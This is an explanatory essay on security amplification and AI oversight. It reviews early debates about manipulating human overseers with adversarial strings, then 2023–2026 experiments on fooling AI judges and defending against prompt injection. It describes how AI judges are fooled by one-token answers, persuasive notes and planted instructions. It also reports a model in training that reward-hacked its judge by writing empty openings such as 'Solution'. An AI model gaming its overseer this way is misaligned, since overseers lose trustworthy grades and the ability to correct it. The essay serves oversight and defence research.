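Closer checking can also expose an overseer to new adversarial inputs. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed deterring misbehaviour with penalties that grow as the overseer's chance of catching it falls. In his example, a model may have plagiarized from a library too large to search, so the overseer compares its work with a random selection of books. If plagiarism earns one point and she has a 1-in-1,000 chance of catching it, a penalty of 2,000 points makes the expected reward about −1. For other kinds of deception, she could read random strings of advice about what the model might be hiding. But Saunders warned that some strings might convince her that safe actions are forbidden. Because the penalty is so large, honest work would have no higher expected reward than plagiarism if such strings fooled her in one check out of 1,000.

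### Filters, rulebooks and their critics

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful about training. He expected it to change a model gradually, so that a team built from an earlier version could spot an attack as it developed and retrain the model from just before that point. Dai objected that both model and overseer are weak in the early rounds, and that future training methods might not be gradual. The two turned out to have different training setups in mind. Hubinger assumed the model would learn its answers by imitation, with rewards used only to encourage transparency. Dai was much more optimistic about that version but believed Christiano and Ought planned to reward answers as well.

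Hubinger also thought that a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive with AI systems built without such limits. He preferred to handle strange inputs with "something like filtered-HCH". As the name suggests, this would screen what reaches the people in the tree instead of cutting it into tiny pieces, so they could read whole sentences and use their full abilities. But the filter has to read the dangerous questions to remove them, so it must withstand attack itself.

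In a 2022 paper for his philosophy PhD programme, David Udell asked which questions might turn the person in HCH against their original goals. Political arguments worried him least, since the designers can choose someone thoughtful and warn that person in advance. Threats worried him more. A copy of the person might run a theorem-proving program and receive a valid proof that many simulated versions of the person will be tortured unless the copy obeys. Some short strings, perhaps even nonsense, might also change a person's goals, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure.

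Udell proposed to combine several defences:

- a rulebook that forbids open-ended computer searches and tells copies to decline certain subjects, such as politics
- a limit on how much one copy can send to another
- additional copies who review the others' work and remove any that seem corrupted, at roughly double the cost
- a debate between AI assistants about whether a question is too manipulative to read.

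He thought the problem was tractable because people have rarely written texts that overturn a reader's goals, and because the rulebook would keep HCH close to ordinary human thinking. He accepted that the result would be slower and less capable than its competitors.

Readers found weaknesses in most of this. Udell had suggested that 280 characters leave little room for a convincing ideological argument, though he did not rule one out. But 280 characters is about 50 words, more than the 38 that Saunders matched to the unsafe figure of 10³⁰. One reader added that a short message only has to lead a copy to ask a question whose answer continues the persuasion. The same reader doubted the rulebook, because a model trained on someone who follows the rules may have been given no examples of what that person does when he has an unusually strong reason to break them.

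Another reader asked about adversaries outside HCH. A hostile AI could search for a message that looks innocent but causes some copy to write a dangerous question itself. HCH would then be exposed to the attack even if it never ran a risky search. Udell answered that he had assumed no such adversary had access to HCH yet. That assumption may be reasonable for an early research assistant, but it doesn't cover Christiano's problem, which includes attackers smarter than the team.

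Ideas can also take over a group without an adversary. Another comment compared such ideas to attractors, states that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. A pattern of flashing lights that makes each viewer pass it on would be a poor attractor, because a small copying error could break it. A stronger one would look like an exaggerated form of ordinary human nature, such as a grievance that each person repairs by restating it in his own words. Udell said this had changed his view considerably. Christiano's defence against magic phrases, having copies vary their wording at random, would do little against an idea that people restore whenever they paraphrase it.

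## Tests on AI overseers, 2023 to 2026

Christiano and his critics mostly pictured a human overseer, but researchers can't test many arguments on one person and erase her memory after each. Today the overseer is often an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, frequently to provide the reward in training. Researchers can measure how secure a judge is because they can attack it repeatedly, restarting it in the same state each time.

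*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranked oversight schemes by the risk that the system in training would exploit the models overseeing it. It rated the risk high for debate between AI systems and for training on a learned reward, but medium for iterated amplification by imitation. A model that only imitates has little to gain from fooling its overseer. However, copies of a model are well placed to exploit one another, and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions, a danger that FAR.AI linked to security amplification. FAR.AI called these ratings subjective, and they are now mostly of historical interest.

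### How little it takes to fool one judge

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run. An AI judge compared a model's answers with the correct ones and rewarded those it judged to match. The model stopped solving problems and began writing short openings such as "Solution", because the judge rewarded them. Training had found a flaw in the overseer without anyone looking for one, as Wei Dai had worried it might.

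The researchers then tried ten answers that contained no solution on a range of judges. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank space as correct 35.9% of the time, a lone colon 24.4% of the time, and "Let's solve this problem step by step" 53.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted the ten answers 87.6% of the time on average. Both models date from 2024, and newer judges may not accept these answers.

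Zhao and colleagues also tested a simple group, in which five copies of a judge each reasoned step by step and the majority verdict counted. Averaged over five sets of questions, the larger Qwen judge's false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but a smaller judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On the school maths problems, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Voting alone could not have caused such a large rise, so step-by-step reasoning must have made each copy easier to fool, and the vote did not correct the error they shared.

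Two other changes helped. Retraining a judge on 20,000 empty openings, all marked as wrong, reduced its false positives to nearly zero, even on phrases not among the examples. This fixes a weakness people have already found, whereas Christiano wanted a method that works without finding the weakness first. The other change was to hide the question and show the judge only the two answers. The larger Qwen judge's false positives then fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. Showing a judge less can evidently make it safer, but this judge still read everything the attacker wrote, and a judge often needs the question to grade an answer.

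Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied the same process under controlled conditions. He trained two small models on school maths problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, fared as follows under three judges from one model family:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Correct answers on new problems, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted in training, steps 101–150 |
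|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 47% |

Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of his two models gained 5.4 points, so the judge had limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge accepted the answer.

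Wang also counted the training steps it took for the share of wrong answers a judge accepted to rise halfway from its starting level to 100%. For the smaller model, this took about 19 steps against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 26 against the 3-billion one. Against the 7-billion judge, three of the four runs did not reach that point in 150 to 250 steps. A test of security amplification needs this kind of measurement. But a bigger judge is a different, tougher grader, and the experiment was not designed to test groups of judges. Replacing the 7-billion judge with a team of 1.5-billion ones would address Christiano's question much more closely.

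### Giving the same model more time

Early evidence suggested that the other form of amplification, letting one agent work for longer, helps but may not be enough. Researchers at FAR.AI had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in 97% of games. Letting KataGo search further ahead made it harder to exploit, but the attack still worked when KataGo used ten million search steps, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

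Results for language models were more encouraging. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. They varied the amount of reasoning and gave the models no training against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve a sum and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. Other attacks hid instructions in web pages or came from an AI attacker that learned from up to 25 failed attempts. On tasks with a clear right answer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

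Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, so the difficulty roughly doubled on a measure close to Christiano's measure of security. But the three levels in between all took about 16 attempts, so the results give little reason to expect that another increase in reasoning would double the difficulty again.

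More reasoning did not always help:

- When people asked for harmful information, the AI attacker could usually reword the request until answering no longer clearly broke the rules.
- An attack that Zaremba and colleagues call "think less" persuaded o1-mini to cut its reasoning short, though a monitor could notice the unusually short reasoning.
- Images altered to fool a model remained effective. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning.

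Ambiguous requests matter most for oversight, because a question like "Is this a good transit report?" gives a persuasive author more scope to influence the answer than a clear rule like "Ignore the text between the markers". Zaremba and colleagues mostly tested models that were carrying out tasks, not grading. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges with 15 attacks and eight defences, and found that reasoning models were not consistently harder to fool. The defence that stopped the most attacks also made the judges considerably less useful.

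Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 smaller open models. They controlled how long the models reasoned by cutting the reasoning off or prompting the model to continue. One of the models, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in its input about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and about 75% of the time with 16,000 tokens.

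They found the opposite pattern when they assumed that attackers could read the reasoning and counted an attack as successful if unwanted content appeared anywhere in it. By that measure, another model's resistance fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens is harmful is at least

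1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If p is one in 10,000, the probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Leaked content is a serious problem if the reasoning contains a password, but a judge may mention a planted instruction only to reject it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such content matters less when the attacker wants to change the final answer, so their result does not show that longer reasoning makes a grade easier to corrupt. Models that act while they reason are more exposed. In a simulation where models could call outside tools while reasoning, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87%.

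Extra computation helps much more in some cases than in others. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose that it mainly helps models that are already fairly robust, because a model has to understand a manipulated input before it can apply its instructions to it. They compared three models that answer questions about images and had been trained against attacks to different degrees. They added computation by repeating a warning in the prompt up to five times, and counted how many rounds of adjusting the image an attacker needed. Under their strongest attack, the count rose from 25 to 63 for the most robust model and from 6.2 to 7.4 for the least robust.

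Christiano had likewise required the starting policy to be fairly secure. The parallel is suggestive, but the evidence comes from altered images, and misleading arguments may work differently. All these experiments on reasoning compare a model with a version of itself that has more resources, as the definition requires, but none was designed to test whether a fast model trained on the slower one's answers would keep the added security.

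### Splitting the checklist

*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) has the title closest to Christiano's idea, but it splits up the list of things to check and leaves the material whole. If the transit report had to meet 100 criteria, 25 copies of a judge might check four each, but every copy would read all two hundred pages, including the most persuasive paragraph. Under meta-execution, nearly all the copies would never see that paragraph. The experiments therefore show whether dividing the judging protects a team, but they can't show whether hiding material does.

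Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting a grading task among a group of model calls with giving it all to a single call to the same model, with or without the whole group's computing budget. They used material that experts had already graded: legal documents, reports of clinical trials and attempts to reproduce AI research. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On a research submission with 116 criteria, their strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.60 in a single call with either budget and 0.79 when the task was split. On the legal documents, splitting raised agreement only from 0.61 to 0.66. On the clinical reports, with 22 questions each, it helped only the weakest judge.

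Their explanation is that an overloaded judge leaves some criteria unchecked. When they asked a judge with 174 criteria which ones it had actually checked, it reported checking 16%. They write the chance of catching a criterion that the work fails to meet as

ρ · g(b/n) · h(n),

where n is the number of criteria in the call and b is its budget. Here ρ is the chance that the evidence could reveal the failure at all, g rises with the budget per criterion, and h falls once there are more criteria than the model can keep track of. Suppose ρ and g are both 0.9 and overload has reduced h to 0.5. The judge then catches about 40% of failures. Splitting the list brings h back to nearly 1 without changing the budget per criterion, and the judge catches about 81%.

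An attacker can exploit the unchecked criteria. In the main attack, an AI model wrote eight notes arguing that the work met every criterion, and the attacker kept the one that won the most approvals. The work itself stayed the same. For four research submissions, Opus 4.8 accepted the following shares of criteria that the experts had marked as unmet:

| Submission | Single judge, one note | Single judge, best of eight notes | Split judge, best of eight notes |
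|---|---|---|---|
| pinn | 8% | 30% | 4% |
| all-in-one | 15% | 41% | 36% |
| rice | 17% | 25% | 23% |
| stay-on-topic | 3% | 7% | 4% |

Splitting helped every time, by an average of nine percentage points, but excluding one submission lowers that average to about three. Splitting gave no reliable protection for independent pieces of code, which the judge could already check well in one batch.

Another attack targeted criteria that the judge did examine. On legal work, the attacker wrote a memo with a plausible argument for each criterion. The researchers first picked the best of six memos against the single judge and reused it against the other arrangements, which makes the test easier for them. They then let the attacker adapt to each arrangement separately, over five rounds, by revealing which criteria it still rejected. They also added an opposing advocate, another copy of the model that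 argues against each claim before a final copy decides. The results for Opus 4.8 were:

| | Single judge | Split judge | Split judge with opposing advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet criteria accepted, best of six memos | 51% | 40% | 16% |
| Unmet criteria accepted at least once in five adaptive rounds | 52% | 55% | 39% |
| Met criteria wrongly rejected, best of six memos | 4% | 6% | 26% |

Once the attacker adapted, splitting alone gave no advantage on this measure. The adaptive figures cover only 12 documents per arrangement and add up successes across five memos, so no single memo did that well. On individual memos, the split judge did slightly better, accepting 20% of unmet criteria in the last round compared with 27% for the single judge. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker eventually got both the single and the split judge to approve 96% of unmet criteria, and the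 group with an advocate to approve 56%.

The results with an opposing advocate are the best evidence here that copies of one model can be harder to fool as a group than alone. But some of the gain with Opus 4.8 may come from rejecting more overall, since its overall agreement with the lawyers was no higher under the adaptive attack. With Sonnet 4.6, agreement was clearly higher, at 0.40 compared with 0.07 for splitting alone.

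In a variant closer to Christiano's procedure, one copy breaks a criterion into two to four smaller checks, other copies carry them out, and a final copy combines their answers without rereading the submission. Against the best of six memos, Opus 4.8 accepted 34% of unmet criteria with this variant, compared with 40% for plain splitting. However, without an attacker, agreement with the experts fell by 0.15 on legal work, which fits Dai's point that some judgements can't be broken into parts. The variant wasn't tested against the adaptive attacker, so its small advantage may not hold there.

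Finer splitting also uses more input tokens, because every call includes the whole submission. With Sonnet 4.6, checking one criterion per call used 1.16 million input tokens, and agreement with the experts was 0.73. Checking 32 criteria per call used about 51,000, and agreement was 0.86. Akinwande and colleagues therefore recommend groups as large as the judge can handle, whereas low-bandwidth oversight requires tiny pieces.

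The groups in these experiments consist of the model under test, and on legal work an attacker targeted the whole group. But the experiments measured how much an attacker achieved in a fixed number of attempts, not how many attempts a given success required. They also did not include training a new model on the group's verdicts or building a second group from such a model. They were not designed to show whether security would grow from one round to the next.

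### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Designers of AI assistants have come closer to hiding material, but their reason is to guard against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in data that an assistant will read. For example, if a city official asks an assistant to summarize the bids for a tunnel and email the summary to the council, one bid might contain a hidden instruction to send the rival bids to the bidder who wrote it.

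*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes CaMeL, a system that uses two language models to protect against instructions hidden in the data an AI reads. If an official asks for a summary of bids to be sent to the council, the planning model reads only that request and writes a short program that fetches the bids, summarizes them, and sends the result. Another model reads the bids but has no tools, so it can only return information. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before taking an action such as sending an email. Because the planning model never reads the bids, an instruction hidden in them cannot add a step to its program.

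The program's variables work much like the pointers in meta-execution, so the planner can write "summarize [bids]" without opening [bids]. But in CaMeL, one model still reads the hostile text in full, whereas Christiano wanted to divide the judgement itself. A misleading bid can therefore produce a misleading summary, even though it can't redirect the email. An AI judge would have the same problem. If the transit report fools the model that reads it into returning a grade of ten out of ten, the software will deliver that grade as planned.

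That difference also helps to explain why CaMeL reduces task completion so little. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing assistants that use tools, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. Low-bandwidth oversight would probably reduce completion far more, because no copy could read a whole bid. CaMeL's protection against added steps holds even when the attacker knows the design, because it doesn't depend on either model spotting the attack. But it was designed to control what an assistant does with untrusted data, not to make a group's judgement more secure than its members' or to preserve that security through distillation.
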